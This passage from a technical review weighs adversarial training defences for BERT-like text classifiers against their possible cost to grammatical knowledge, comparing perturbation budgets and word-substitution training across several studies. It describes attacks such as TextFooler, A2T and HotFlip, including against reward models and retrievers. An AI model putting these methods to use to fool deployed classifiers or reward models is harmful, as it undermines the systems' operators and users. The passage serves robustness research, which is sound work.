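Their remedy is to train on the loss L(x + βΣw_iδ_i), where the weights w_i set how much each step counts and β sets the overall strength of the perturbation. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the loss.

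For BERT, this mostly improved robustness, with about the same loss of clean accuracy. On SST-2, it raised PGD's accuracy under TextFooler from 12.96% to 16.06% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.11% to 88.99%, so PGD classified 29 fewer clean sentences correctly than ordinary fine-tuning did, instead of 28. The method recovered 0.9 of the 3.6 points of clean accuracy that PGD had lost on QNLI, 0.28 of 1.08 on AG News, and 0.13 of 0.78 on IMDB. Added to FreeLB, it slightly lowered accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB and AG News.

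This is expected given the set-up. Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not vary β, which controls the trade-off between the penalty and the clean loss. They used the values implied by the original methods, k for PGD and (k + 1)/2 for FreeLB, and left other values for future work.

The results look better for RoBERTa and for DeBERTa, another improved version of BERT. With PGD, each model classified seven fewer of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly. Adaptive weighting reduced that drop to one sentence for RoBERTa and two for DeBERTa, though differences of a few sentences could easily be due to chance.

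### More steps and no limit on length

*Searching for an Effective Defender* reports a more favourable pattern. The researchers varied ε while keeping the step size fixed. They don't name the dataset for this experiment, but the accuracies match their other results on AG News, where ordinary BERT scored 94.5% on clean texts and 19.1% under the TextFooler attack.

| Budget ε | PGD, clean | PGD, attacked | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, attacked |
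|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 95.4% | 30.5% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 95.5% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% |
| No limit | 95.2% | 45.2% | 94.9% | 45.8% |

The researchers write that both kinds of accuracy increase with ε. This isn't true of FreeLB, whose clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points when ε rose from 0.1 to 1. It was still above that of ordinary BERT.

The last two rows are identical because the perturbation never grew to length 1. After t steps of length α, a perturbation that starts near zero can be at most about tα long, so once the limit ε is larger than that, only the number and size of the steps restrict its length. The researchers therefore removed the limit and increased the number of steps, calling the result FreeLB++. With 30 steps on AG News, it scored 95.1% on clean texts and 51.5% under TextFooler. With ten steps on IMDB, it raised clean accuracy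 from 92.1% to 93.2% and accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 45.3%.

Stronger perturbations can still reduce clean accuracy, which peaked at five steps for both methods. Robust accuracy peaked later, at ten steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB. Between those peaks, robust accuracy rose as clean accuracy fell, and beyond them both fell. The researchers suggest that very large perturbations produce examples too unlike the originals to be useful.

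This makes the disagreement with Zhu, Liu and colleagues smaller than it looks. Clean accuracy can rise with a mild perturbation and then decline as the perturbation grows, so a study that tests only perturbations beyond the peak will show only the decline. The two studies also trained their models differently. Their ordinary BERT classifiers scored 91.90% and 94.5% on AG News, a difference of 2.6 points, which is larger than any effect of PGD or FreeLB on clean accuracy that either study found on this dataset. A one-point drop in clean accuracy is therefore meaningful only against a baseline from the same study.

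The strength of a perturbation depends on how its total distance is divided into steps, as well as on the distance itself. Zhu, Liu and colleagues kept the total distance (the number of steps times the step size) at 0.4 and varied the split from two steps of 0.2 to seven of 0.057. Robust accuracy was best with five or six steps.

### Why an ε of 0.4 means little by itself

Perturbation budgets in published work differ by a factor of tens of thousands. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) used a budget of 5.0 for the method of Miyato and colleagues, applied to a recurrent network. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried 0.1 to 0.4 on BERT. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.15 to 0.6 for FreeLB. Tamber and colleagues used 0.0039 for a search model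 with BERT's architecture and 0.00012 for a larger model that scores chatbot answers.

The effect of a perturbation depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the weights that read them by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but a perturbation of 0.4 then has only the effect that 0.04 had before. Miyato and colleagues noticed that training could therefore make the perturbation insignificant by enlarging the embeddings. To prevent this, they rescaled the embeddings so that each number has a variance of 1. A vector of 256 such numbers is typically about 16 long, so a perturbation of 5.0 is about a third of the length of one word's vector.

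*Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature* (2020) also warns that the length of the embeddings affects the choice of ε. For word embeddings, it uses an ε of 0.01 in one training procedure and 2 in another.

Text length also matters when the limit applies to a whole text. A perturbation of size 0.4, spread evenly over the 17 words of an average SST-2 sentence, moves each word by 0.4/√17 ≈ 0.10. Over the 201 words of an average IMDB review, it moves each word by only 0.03.

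The stated budget may also be larger than the perturbation. Abouzaid and colleagues take three steps of 0.025 to 0.15 each, which can move the perturbation at most 0.075 to 0.45 from its random starting point.

The loss function can also change how much effect a given ε has. Tamber and colleagues train a search model that compares texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and their loss divides each cosine by 0.01. Raising one passage's cosine by 0.01 therefore multiplies its odds against another passage by e ≈ 2.7. This probably helps explain why their ε is 25 to 100 times smaller than the values Ebrahimi and colleagues used on a model of the same design.

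### Two better yardsticks

Perturbation budgets would be easier to compare as multiples of the distance from a word to its nearest neighbour in the embedding space. Rescaling the embeddings changes the budget and this distance by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the nearest neighbour is at distance d, a budget of d is enough to replace one word with its neighbour, and replacing m words takes d√m. TextFooler changed about one word in six in short film reviews, or roughly three words in a 20-word review, which takes a budget of about 1.7d.

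Sato and colleagues made perturbations readable by pushing each word only towards its ten nearest neighbours. In one favourable review, for example, the perturbation pushed "better" towards "worse". On IMDB, the method reduced the error from 7.05% to 6.08%, about as much as unrestricted perturbations did (6.12%).

That example shows the danger of a large budget. If the budget covers the distance from "better" to "worse", training pushes the classifier to give both the same label, although the correct label may have changed. The same problem arises with grammar, because other forms of a word can be close neighbours. In another example from Sato and colleagues, a model trained to detect grammatical errors correctly flagged "thank you for having choose", but missed the error when "choosing" replaced "choose". Training with a budget that covers the distance between "themselves" and "herself"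 would reward a topic classifier for ignoring the difference. Adversarial training might therefore protect a model's grasp of grammar at small budgets and weaken it at large ones.

The distance to the nearest word doesn't measure how strongly the network or its loss reacts to a change. A more practical measure is the robustness gained under a fixed attack. On SST-2, FreeLB with adaptive weights scored 15.69% under TextFooler and 91.63% on clean texts, while plain PGD scored 12.96% and 89.11%. Greater robustness alone therefore doesn't explain PGD's loss of performance on clean texts, since FreeLB with adaptive weights was more robust and still did better on them.

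This comparison is valid only if every study uses the same attack at the same strength. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model they had trained to resist simple text edits. A modest search for harmful edits succeeded in 9.28% of cases, and a larger one in 78.01%. Without figures for robust accuracy, nobody can place Ebrahimi and colleagues' models on this scale.

### A budget chosen by a grammar test

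Ebrahimi and colleagues chose among four perturbation budgets using one of the grammar tests they reported. Luck in that choice can't explain the film-review model's leads of 10 and 20 points. If all four budgets were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of the four scores would on average be only about 0.7 points too high.

Because of how ε was chosen, the result shows only that at least one budget protects grammar, not that adversarial training does so in general or what happens as ε grows. The published scores would look the same even if the other three budgets had damaged grammar. Choosing ε for robustness might well have led to a different value.

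The study includes one comparison of strengths, between a single step and 20 steps. On shuffled opinion and fact snippets, the one-step model scored 77.70%, below the ordinary model but above the 20-step one. The order was the same on AG News and DBpedia, but the differences were smaller. On film reviews, the one-step model was slightly less sensitive to word order than the ordinary one. More thorough adversarial training thus tended to make classifiers depend more on word order. However, this isn't a measure of grammar, and more steps aren't the same as a larger perturbation budget.

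### Strengths chosen by their clean loss

Tamber and colleagues found that robustness and effectiveness often improved together. They studied retrievers, which search a large collection for relevant passages, rerankers, which reorder the results, and reward models, which score chatbot answers. The table shows their results for one-step PGD. For retrievers and rerankers, effectiveness is the quality of the ten highest-ranked results. For reward models, it is agreement with preferred answers. The last column gives the average number of steps an attacker making simple edits needed to push a bad text above a good one, counting failed attacks as 512 steps.

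| Model | Budget ε | Clean development loss | Effectiveness | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | None | 0.879 | 57.0 | 62.7 |
| Retriever | 0.0010 | 0.874 | 57.4 | 64.9 |
| Retriever | 0.0039 | 0.860 | 58.1 | 80.2 |
| Retriever | 0.0156 | 0.883 | 57.3 | 124 |
| Reranker | None | 0.660 | 61.5 | 122 |
| Reranker | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 61.6 | 134 |
| Reranker | 0.0020 | 0.630 | 62.2 | 168 |
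| Reranker | 0.0078 | 0.637 | 62.8 | 213 |
| Reward model | None | 0.184 | 63.3 | 97.9 |
| Reward model | 0.00003 | 0.177 | 63.3 | 161 |
| Reward model | 0.00012 | 0.174 | 63.3 | 148 |
| Reward model | 0.00049 | 0.176 | 62.8 | 168 |

But they chose these budgets partly by their effect on clean loss. For the medium strength, they took the budget with the lowest loss on clean development data. For the low and high strengths, they aimed for a loss above that minimum but below the loss without adversarial training. Budgets that clearly damaged performance on clean data were therefore unlikely to appear in the results.

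The researchers didn't follow the rule strictly. Across their training methods, three high-strength retrievers had losses of 0.880, 0.881 and 0.883, slightly above the baseline of 0.879. The effectiveness scores come from separate benchmarks, so the rule doesn't guarantee the gains. Those gains show that useful strengths exist, as the grammar results of Ebrahimi and colleagues do for syntax, but they don't show how quickly performance declines beyond those strengths.

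Raising the retriever's perturbation budget from 0.0039 to 0.0156 made attacks harder but lowered average effectiveness from 58.1 to 57.3. The average was still above the baseline because gains on other benchmarks, such as finding evidence for factual claims, offset a fall from 51.6 to 42.5 on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries. A model can lose much of one ability while its average improves, which is a reason to test grammar directly as the budget grows.

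The gain in robustness is also limited. The gradient-based HotFlip attack succeeded against the retriever every time at all three perturbation strengths, and PGD only increased the average number of steps the attack needed from 16.2 to at most 21.8.

A slightly worse clean loss doesn't always make a model less useful. Tamber and colleagues trained a larger reward model with a strong combination of PGD and other methods, and its clean loss was 0.158, compared with 0.157 without adversarial training. They then used both reward models to train chat models and had another language model compare the answers. The chat model trained with the robust reward model won more comparisons than it lost in both settings. In one of them, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%.

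### The missing curve

No published study appears to plot grammar scores against the adversarial training budget. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* tracks BERT's syntax scores as the model trains on film reviews, but it varies the length of ordinary fine-tuning. Work on chat models compares different strengths of adversarial training, but it measures general usefulness rather than grammar.

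A curve of linguistic competence against perturbation size would need several training runs at each perturbation budget, from zero up to the point where training fails, with the budgets fixed in advance. It would also need clean and robust accuracy for every model, because a high grammar score at a large budget wouldn't by itself show that the defence had worked. If a classifier collapses early and gives every text the same answer, it sends almost no training signal back to the encoder, which might then keep nearly all its grammar even though the model is useless as a classifier.

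## Embedding noise versus word substitutions

The models that retained more knowledge of syntax after adversarial training were trained on perturbed word embeddings. Real attackers replace words, so training on word substitutions is the more direct defence. It may also affect the model differently from embedding noise. Altinisik and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same film reviews.

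### Eight models under four attacks

They fine-tuned BERT in eight ways on each of two datasets, MR and IMDB. One was ordinary fine-tuning. Two used embedding-space training, one with PGD and the other with local distribution smoothness (LDS), which penalises changes in the model's predictions under a perturbation.

Three of the methods trained on word substitutions. A2T picks near-synonyms by comparing word vectors, while A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack use a masked language model to propose words that fit the context. The remaining two added rewritten texts that weren't designed to mislead the model. SSMBA masks words and fills the gaps with a language model's predictions, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back.

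The table shows each model's clean accuracy on the dataset it was trained on, its accuracy on Yelp reviews (which none of the models were trained on), and the average success rate of four attacks that replace words.

| Training | MR: clean | MR: on Yelp | MR: attack success | IMDB: clean | IMDB: on Yelp | IMDB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 87.06% | 62.0% | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% |
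| PGD | 86.59% | 88.16% | 60.5% | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% |
| LDS | 86.49% | 81.80% | 61.5% | 93.24% | 92.09% | 71.4% |
| A2T | 83.58% | 83.62% | 56.1% | 92.59% | 89.97% | 59.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 83.90% | 81.79% | 57.2% | 92.70% | 89.15% | 49.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 84.61% | 80.41% | 56.1% | 92.63% | 90.04% | 52.6% |
| SSMBA | 85.24% | 87.72% | 60.3% | 93.49% | 91.17% | 61.0% |
| Back-translation | 84.96% | 87.77% | 56.5% | 93.44% | 91.50% | 41.6% |

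PGD gave the best accuracy in all four columns, but on average it barely defended the model on MR and made it easier to attack on IMDB. Word-substitution training lowered the average attack success rate in every case. It also lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and models trained this way on MR lost 3.4 to 6.7 points on Yelp. LDS, which trains in embedding space, lost 5.3 points on Yelp, so embedding-space training doesn't always transfer well to new data either.

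The averages for PGD combine two opposite effects. On MR, PGD training cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 33.8% to 20.9%, the lowest of all eight models, but raised TextFooler's from 82.1% to 87.8%. On IMDB, A2T's success rate fell from 59.5% to 43.0% while TextFooler's rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. This may be because A2T uses the gradient to decide which words to replace, and PGD training makes the gradient smaller and perhaps less informative, whereas TextFooler uses only the model's outputs.

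Altinisik and colleagues also limited the perturbations to a length of 0.003, less than a thirtieth of the smallest limit that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried. The defence may therefore have been poor because the perturbations were so small, rather than because they were applied to embeddings.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on altered text is "indispensable" for language models. But back-translation, which isn't adversarial, gave the lowest attack success rate on IMDB, 41.6%, and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. Training took 210 minutes, about a seventh as long as with word substitution. On MR, back-translation was within half a point of the best defence. The researchers suggest that it works well on IMDB because long reviews allow more varied rewordings.

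### A2T in its original study

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T, an attack designed to make word-substitution training practical. A2T ranks all the words in a text with a single forward and backward pass, whereas TextFooler needs a separate forward pass for each word. It then tries up to 20 near-synonyms per word and changes at most 10% of the words. Each replacement must have the same part of speech and a similar vector, and the whole sentence must stay similar in meaning, as measured by a small language model. In a speed comparison, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268.

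Their results for clean accuracy were opposite in direction to those of Altinisik and colleagues. A2T raised clean accuracy in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. For BERT, it rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and from 85.40% to 85.61% on MR. The two exceptions were on SNLI, where BERT lost 0.13 points and RoBERTa lost 0.40. A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases.

Yoo and Qi think this is because a masked language model predicts words that are likely in the context, whether or not they preserve the meaning. In "The film was ___", "dull" fits as well as "superb". Near-synonyms are closer in meaning to the original word but may not fit the sentence.

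It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about A2T. On MR, the difference could be chance, because the test set in Yoo and Qi's study has only 1,000 reviews. On IMDB, with 25,000 test reviews, one study found a gain of 0.5 points and the other a loss of 0.9. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test reviews, and differences in the training runs are a more likely cause. Both studies found that BERT trained on MR with A2T did worse on data from another source, with accuracy falling from 90.60% to 88.45% in Yoo and Qi's experiments.

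Word-substitution training also doesn't reliably stop other attacks. On IMDB, A2T training cut the success rate of the A2T attack from 42.9% to 12.7%, but it cut TextFooler's only from 85.0% to 66.0%. On MR, TextFooler succeeded 90.6% of the time after A2T training, compared with 91.6% against the ordinary model. Altinisik and colleagues, however, found that A2T training made BERT more vulnerable to TextFooler on IMDB (86.5%, up from 80.6%).

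Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, report similarly mixed results. They trained BERT to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with and without 10% adversarial examples. On hate speech, the adversarial examples lowered clean accuracy from 78.07% to 75.8% and raised the A2T attack's success rate from 30.61% to 33.92%. On the other two datasets, the adversarial examples made the attack slightly less successful.

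The experiment also provides a little evidence about forgetting. After the last stage of training, the ordinary model's accuracy on political bias had dropped from 69.48% to 62.42%, while the adversarially trained model's had dropped only from 69.23% to 68.18%. On hate speech, both ended at about 70%. Training with adversarial examples didn't make BERT forget earlier tasks faster in this experiment, though accuracy on those tasks doesn't show whether the model kept its grammar.

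### Bad substitutions

Word-substitution training assumes that the original label still fits the altered text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which it doesn't. A reviewer wrote that the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counts as a successful attack because the classifier's answer changes from favourable to unfavourable, although most readers would also judge the altered sentence unfavourable. Training on that sentence with its original favourable label teaches the model that "baffling" and "sappy" are praise.

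They asked people to rate whether such changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average, and those of GeneticAttack, another attack, scored 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and errors like "a grates" rose from 20 to 294.

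In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) study four word-substitution attacks on BERT and estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed don't preserve meaning. If so, attack success rates greatly overstate how fragile ordinary classifiers are. A low success rate may also be a bad sign, since a model can achieve it by keeping its answer when the correct answer has changed.

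Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires replacement words and the resulting sentences to be much closer to the originals, and it rejects any replacement that adds a grammatical error. On MR, its success rate against BERT was 10.6%, compared with 86.6% for the original TextFooler. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version produced 825.

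The researchers added each set to the original training data and fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered clean accuracy, while the strict examples slightly raised it. This fits the idea that bad examples lower accuracy, but the TextFooler set was also nine times as large. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have separated the effect of quality from the effect of size.

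Neither set made BERT significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds and suggested that the earlier study may have trained only one model of each kind.

Grammar seems to matter less than meaning here. When Morris and colleagues removed the grammar check from the strict attack, its success rate on MR rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Removing the requirement that each replacement be similar to the original word raised it to 52.9%. However, the grammar check may have made little difference only because the similarity rules already excluded many ungrammatical replacements.

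### Training on grammatical errors

If ungrammatical training text were harmful in itself, adding grammatical errors to the training data should lower accuracy on clean text. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) tried this in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*. They collected eight types of error from essays by learners of English, such as wrong prepositions, wrong verb forms and failures of subject–verb agreement. A search similar to TextFooler's then inserted the errors that most reduced the model's confidence, changing at most 15% of the words.

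On MRPC, a dataset in which the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, adding a small number of corrupted examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on corrupted text from 46% to 82% and barely changed its accuracy on clean text. This is only one dataset, and it may be an easy case, because a wrong preposition seldom changes whether two sentences are paraphrases, so the original label usually remains correct.

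One of the eight error types, "word choice", replaced a word with a synonym from WordNet, so not all the errors were grammatical in the ordinary sense. In the successful attacks on ordinary BERT on MRPC, 93 of the 198 errors were word choice errors and 57 were agreement errors.

Training on agreement errors rewards a model for giving "the company says" and "the company say" the same label. BERT might learn to do this without losing its knowledge of agreement. Yin and colleagues trained probes to detect errors from BERT's frozen layers, and the best layers reached an average accuracy of 87.8% across the error types. But they probed BERT only before adversarial training. Running the same probes on the retrained model would show whether it still represents the errors it has learned to ignore.

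### Models that ignore antonyms

A model can also be too stable. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call an example "fickle" if a harmless change alters the model's answer, and "obstinate" if a change that should alter the answer doesn't. For example, a model that accepts a question as a paraphrase of "How do I gain weight?" should not also accept it as a paraphrase of "How do I lose weight?"

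They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from Quora. To create obstinate examples, they replaced one word with an antonym from WordNet. An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its original answer. The table shows the MNLI results, including those for BAT-Triplet, the better of two remedies they tested.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
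|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.01% | 36.63% | 57.48% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.44% | 21.67% | 56.51% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.81% | 10.61% | 63.33% |
| BERT, BAT-Triplet | 84.66% | 25.70% | 34.25% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.74% | 30.86% | 55.86% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 86.98% | 19.78% | 56.84% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.18% | 10.00% | 67.15% |
| RoBERTa, BAT-Triplet | 87.44% | 27.54% | 33.02% |

SAFER training made both models much harder to fool with synonyms, but also 6 to 11 points more likely to miss an antonym substitution. Both effects grew when Chen and colleagues trained with smaller batches.

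They present this as a risk of adversarial training in general, but the evidence comes mainly from SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms instead of searching for the most damaging ones. A2T does search, and it lowered BERT's antonym failures slightly on MNLI and from 44.94% to 36.27% on QQP. It raised RoBERTa's failures by only one to two points.

The choice of synonyms may explain the difference. For SAFER, Chen and colleagues used each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from which words occur together. Antonyms occur in similar contexts, so they can be close neighbours, as "good" and "bad" were in the model of Miyato and colleagues. SAFER training may therefore have treated some antonyms as synonyms. A2T uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

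BAT-Triplet adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_{\text{syn}})+m-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\big)$$

d is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts, x_syn is the text with synonyms, x_ant is the text with an antonym, and λ is the weight of the term. The term is zero only if the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin m, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. If the synonym version is at a distance of 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.3, the term is 0.1 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.8. Moving the antonym version to 0.9 reduces the term to 0.2.

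For BERT on MNLI, this cut antonym failures from 57.48% to 34.25% and synonym failures from 36.63% to 25.70%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. On QQP, antonym failures fell from 44.94% to 16.24%. However, synonyms still cause failures on MNLI more than twice as often as they do after SAFER training.

### Whether this is a loss of competence

Recognizing "gain" and "lose" as opposites depends on word meaning, so ignoring antonyms isn't a loss of linguistic competence in the narrow sense of grammar. Chen and colleagues also tested negation, which is closer to grammar, by changing phrases such as "I can do it" to "I can't do it". SAFER training made models more likely to miss the change on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

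Most of the failure was also present before any defence. Ordinary BERT kept its answer for 57% of the antonym replacements on MNLI, and SAFER raised that share by about six points. Some of the unchanged answers were right, because an antonym doesn't always change the relation between two sentences.

SAFER may also have left the distinction between antonyms intact in the model's lower layers, which a probe could check. The success of BAT-Triplet doesn't settle this, because Chen and colleagues trained the BAT-Triplet models separately instead of repairing the ones trained with SAFER.

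*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) describes a defence that deliberately erases distinctions between words, by giving each group of synonyms a single code before the text reaches the classifier. The paper raises the concern that this could harm "subtle linguistic distinctions", and responds with a random-substitution test in which accuracy fell by only 2.4%. But accuracy can't show whether those distinctions survive, just as it can't show whether grammatical knowledge does.

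Similar losses could affect grammar if the permitted replacements include other forms of the same word. Even the strict attack of Morris and colleagues allowed this. It changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive. Training on that pair would encourage the classifier to ignore the singular–plural distinction, as training with a large embedding budget might.

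Small embedding noise might not move the embedding of "film" as far as that of "films". This is a reason to expect word-substitution training to damage a model's grammar more than training with embedding noise does, but the conjecture is untested.

### Syntax scores and robustness scores from different models

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that one kind of adversarial training protects syntax, but other researchers have found that a different kind stops word-level attacks, one that uses word substitutions or searches a much larger region of the embedding space. A developer can't assume that one model will have both benefits.

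The size of the search region may matter more than the kind of perturbation. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, training on adversarial texts roughly doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks on AG News, to 38.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. But FreeLB++, which removes FreeLB's limit on perturbation size, reached 51.5%. The comparison was fair to embedding-space training because no defence could use the attacker's synonym list. If FreeLB++ also preserved syntax, developers would not need word substitution to get both robustness and intact syntax, but the study measured only accuracy and resistance to attack.

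Published grammar tests of models trained on word substitutions are hard to find. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* tests syntax on sentences with replaced words, but its models had no adversarial defence. Recent work still treats word substitutions as harmless. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, defines a robust classifier as one whose answer stays correct under every combination of replacements from each word's nearest neighbours. The definition does not require the new sentence to be grammatical or to have the same correct label as the original.

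Tamber and colleagues trained the same search and reward models with both methods, which makes the comparison cleaner. For reward models at medium strength, training on HotFlip's word replacements cut that attack's success rate from 95.3% to 68.3%, while training on PGD's embedding noise cut it only to 92.7%. HotFlip training lowered average effectiveness by only 0.1 points, but that figure measures the quality of the models' scores, not their grammar.

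Their loss function may help explain why the training did little harm. It penalises the model only when replacing words raises a text's score. If the replacements turn a good answer into nonsense, the model can score it lower without penalty. A text classifier trained on substitutions, by contrast, must give the altered text its original label. A one-way penalty might therefore protect a model without rewarding it for ignoring damaged meaning or grammar.

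To test this for grammar, researchers could train one BERT classifier with PGD, one with word substitution and one with back-translation, match them for robustness under the same attack, and compare their scores on minimal pairs. They could also train a second word-substitution model without swaps between forms of the same word, to see whether those swaps cause any loss. If they do, the second model should do better than the first on agreement but score about the same on grammar that doesn't depend on word forms.

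## Results on sentiment, subjectivity, topic and ontology classification

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversarial training preserved the model's knowledge of grammar better than ordinary fine-tuning did on film reviews (MR), news topics (AG News) and the opinion-or-fact task (SUBJ), but made almost no difference on Wikipedia articles (DBpedia).

### Minimal pairs by dataset

The table gives the adversarial model's score minus the ordinary model's, in percentage points. The first two tests come from the collection that Ebrahimi and colleagues also used to choose the perturbation budget. The rest come from BLiMP.

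| Test | MR | AG News | SUBJ | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (tuning collection) | +10.05 | +1.11 | −0.56 | +0.70 |
| Anaphora agreement (tuning collection) | +20.49 | +25.68 | +15.72 | −1.52 |
| Subject–verb agreement | +3.17 | +1.12 | +2.82 | +1.33 |
| Anaphora agreement | +5.60 | +3.06 | +7.20 | +0.09 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | +4.74 | +1.07 | +1.00 | −0.70 |
| Irregular forms | +9.92 | +1.82 | +2.12 | +0.06 |
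| Argument structure | +1.35 | +1.20 | +1.01 | −0.03 |
| Island effects | +5.67 | +6.80 | −0.39 | −2.29 |
| Tests won by the adversarial model | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The effect of adversarial training on anaphora agreement, the choice between "themselves" and "herself", differed widely between tasks. In the tuning collection, adversarial training raised the score from 65.00% to 90.68% on AG News but lowered it from 95.06% to 93.54% on DBpedia. The drop on DBpedia is small, but it occurred even though this test was used in choosing the budget.

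The adversarial model's eight wins out of eight on a dataset are weaker evidence than eight independent wins, because all eight tests compare the same two models, each from a single training run. The ordinary model could lose every test because of one unlucky run. The tuning collection's anaphora test also contributes a large part of the lead. Without it, the adversarial model's average lead falls from 5.2 to 2.3 points on AG News, from 3.6 to 1.9 on SUBJ and from 7.6 to 5.8 on MR. The benefit is therefore clearly largest on the film reviews in MR, while AG News and SUBJ are too close to rank.

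### Accuracy on shuffled words

Ebrahimi and colleagues also shuffled the words of each development text ten times and measured how often the classifiers still gave the right label.

| Dataset | Ordinary, original order | Ordinary, shuffled | Adversarial, original order | Adversarial, shuffled | Extra points lost by the adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 87.05% | 71.25% | 86.94% | 68.55% | 2.59 |
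| AG News | 94.34% | 90.24% | 93.72% | 88.63% | 0.99 |
| SUBJ | 96.76% | 81.21% | 96.47% | 72.62% | 8.30 |
| DBpedia | 99.37% | 94.57% | 99.33% | 93.95% | 0.58 |

A classifier that only counted words would give the same answer in any order. The more a classifier's score drops when the words are shuffled, the more it relies on their order. Because English expresses much of its sentence structure through word order, Ebrahimi and colleagues take a larger drop as a sign of greater attention to syntax. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework...* (2026), a study of word order in multilingual models, gives this reading some support, citing earlier experiments in which scrambling the input sharply lowered scores on tasks that require syntax.

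But which tasks benefit depends on the measure. Adversarial training increased reliance on word order most on SUBJ, where its average lead on minimal pairs was less than half its lead on MR. On AG News, it did better on every grammar test but barely changed the effect of shuffling.

One reason may be that shuffling also breaks up short phrases such as "not good". *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the words of SST-2 sentences that BERT and two similar models had classified correctly. The models still classified 84.0% of the sentences correctly when words were shuffled individually, and 90.6% when they were shuffled in blocks of three. Keeping the blocks intact thus prevented about two-fifths of the errors, even though the blocks were in random order.

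In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion after rearranging words, word pieces and letters in about 50 ways. Across a range of language tasks, performance fell as the share of broken neighbouring letter pairs rose, and depended much less on how far the letters had moved. The same held for networks without pretraining, which had not learned grammar from raw text. Most of the broken pairs came from scrambling letters inside words, though, so this result bears less directly on shuffled words than that of Pham and colleagues.

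Shuffled text is also unlike the classifier's training data, which alone can cause errors. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) separates this effect from the loss of word-order information. The researchers gave the language model GPT-2 the words of each SST-2 sentence, without their order, and had it search for the most likely arrangement. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91.9% on the original sentences, 80.7% on randomly shuffled ones and 86.0% on GPT-2's rearrangements, averaged over 32 training runs. GPT-2 had no access to the original order, so it could not restore any information that shuffling had removed. Nearly half of the 11.2-point drop must therefore come from the unnatural form of the text. The adversarial SUBJ classifier may likewise depend more on normal-looking text, without making more use of the information in word order.

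Sensitivity to word order doesn't necessarily help a classifier either. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped, then fine-tuned it on SST-2. On shuffled text, it kept 77.0% of its correct answers, compared with 84.3% for a model without the extra training. On normal text, its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.5%. The same training raised accuracy on the inference dataset RTE from 72.2% to 73.2%. If adversarial training improves sentiment classifiers, greater attention to word order is probably not the reason.

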